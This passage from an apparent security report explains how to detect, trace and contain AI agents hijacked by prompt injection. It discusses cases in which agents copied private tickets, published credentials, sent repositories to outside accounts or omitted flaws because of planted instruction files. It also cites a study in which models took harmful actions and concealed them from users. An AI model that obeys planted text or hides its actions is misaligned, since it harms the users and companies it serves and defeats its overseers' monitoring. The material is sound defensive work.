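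If agents sign the messages they send each other, an intruder can't forge a message from the finance agent without that agent's signing key. Signed memory entries would also have made it harder for someone with a stolen AgentCore role to plant false ones. But a signature doesn't show where a message's content came from, so it wouldn't have revealed the origin of the fake repair that Sentry's assistant passed on. Messages that draw on outside text also need a label saying so, and software outside the model has to attach it because a hijacked model could leave it out.

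An approval request should show what the action will do, the system involved and the destination. In Mandiant's test, a request showing only "upload to GitHub" would have looked routine, but one that also named the testers' unfamiliar account might have made somebody stop.

### Does a hijacked agent leave nothing unusual to see?

This claim is right about logins but wrong about most other things, because a hijacked agent can still act very oddly while using its usual account.

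| Case | What looks normal | What may stand out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hijacked agent | The account, address and software | The planted text, and actions that don't fit the task |
| Stolen agent credentials | The account and its permissions | A new address, unfamiliar software, or activity while the agent is idle |
| Installed agent run by malware | The AI tool and the user's account | A package's installation script starting the tool with approval turned off |
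| Attacker's own AI | The victim's own agents, if there are any | The usual signs of an intrusion, perhaps at unusual speed |

In the ServiceNow test, an agent assigned one ticket opened an unrelated private ticket and copied it into the first. In the GitHub attacks, the reviewer published a credential in a comment. Mandiant's assistant sent whole repositories to an account it had no reason to use. Each request was permitted, but anyone comparing the requests with the task would have noticed something wrong. Forever Security's software stopped an agent in a real case because the agent tried to install a package already known to be malicious.

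Attacks on a reviewer's judgement are the exception, because a review that leaves out a flaw looks like any other review. The only trace may be the instruction file in the pull request.

Users have trouble noticing an attack because they mostly see the agent's final answer. Dziemian and colleagues made concealment part of their competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its answer also met the competition's test for concealment. For Opus 4.5, the concealment figure was about 24%. The published success rates mostly count attacks that met both conditions, so they understate how often the models did something harmful. Gemini's published rate was 8.5%. The agent's record of actions would show the concealed ones, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long for people to check by hand.

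Software can check them, but false alarms are then a problem. In the August press release for its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), CrowdStrike reported a rise in leads triggered by AI agents. This counts against the idea that agents are invisible, because it shows that existing detection rules react to them. It doesn't show that the rules find hijackings, since CrowdStrike doesn't say what share of the leads turned out to be attacks.

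Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and an attacker hijacks one every ten days. If the detection software wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks, analysts get about 100 false alarms a day, or 1,000 for every hijacking. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% still leaves about 100 false alarms for every hijacking. These numbers are made up, but real hijackings are probably rare compared with ordinary tasks.

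More specific rules should produce fewer alarms. For example, a rule could flag an agent that reads a stranger's text, opens a secret, and then contacts a new destination in one session. A company can also leave a fake password where no legitimate task would need it, and investigate any agent that tries to use it.

The other cases are easier to detect. Investigators could search for the Drift intruders' addresses and the Nx malware's public repositories. CrowdStrike mentions a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, which should stand out on any usage chart.

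### Linking an action to the text behind it

An investigator who finds that an agent opened a password file will want to know why. The account's login record can't answer that, because the agent logged in properly. OpenAI's minimum log includes who started the task, which agent ran it, the relevant context, each action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. To trace an injection, a company needs more detail about the text:

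- the source, author and version of everything that entered the context, with the time it entered
- a session number that appears on both the text and every action that followed
- for each note in the agent's memory, the session that wrote it and what that session had read

With these records, the investigator can trace the password file to the session, and the session to the stranger's ticket. If the memory records were missing, the investigator could get no further than a false note that the agent saved weeks earlier. Cline's public account includes no record of its agent acting on a malicious issue, which is one reason nobody knows for certain how the token leaked.

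Even a complete log shows only that the agent read the ticket before it opened the file. To test whether the ticket was the cause, the investigator can rerun the task both with and without the ticket, in an isolated copy of the system with fake credentials. Each version needs several runs because a model's behaviour varies. Isbarov and colleagues used the same comparison to show that Claude reported a flaw only if the planted instruction file was absent.

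All this text may include customers' private messages, and OpenAI advises storing references and removing sensitive content where possible. But an attacker can edit or delete a ticket afterwards, and then the reference no longer leads to the original text. A hash would prove that a surviving copy is genuine, but it can't restore a lost one. A reasonable compromise is to keep full copies of outsiders' text for a limited time and let few people read them.

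The logs contain the attacker's instructions, so they can also hijack an agent that reads them. Tenet hijacked Claude Code by planting entries in firewall logs. OpenAI suggests that agents can help reconstruct an incident, but an agent that investigates a hijacking should be able to read the records and do very little else.

Shared names for attacks would make separate investigations easier to compare. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of the main risks, are useful for this and for deciding what to test. Neither measures how well a particular control works.

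When defenders find a hijacked agent, they have to both stop it and revoke its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a token working elsewhere, and that revoking a token doesn't halt work already under way. Defenders also have to remove the planted text from the ticket, file or memory where the agent found it, or the next session may read it again.
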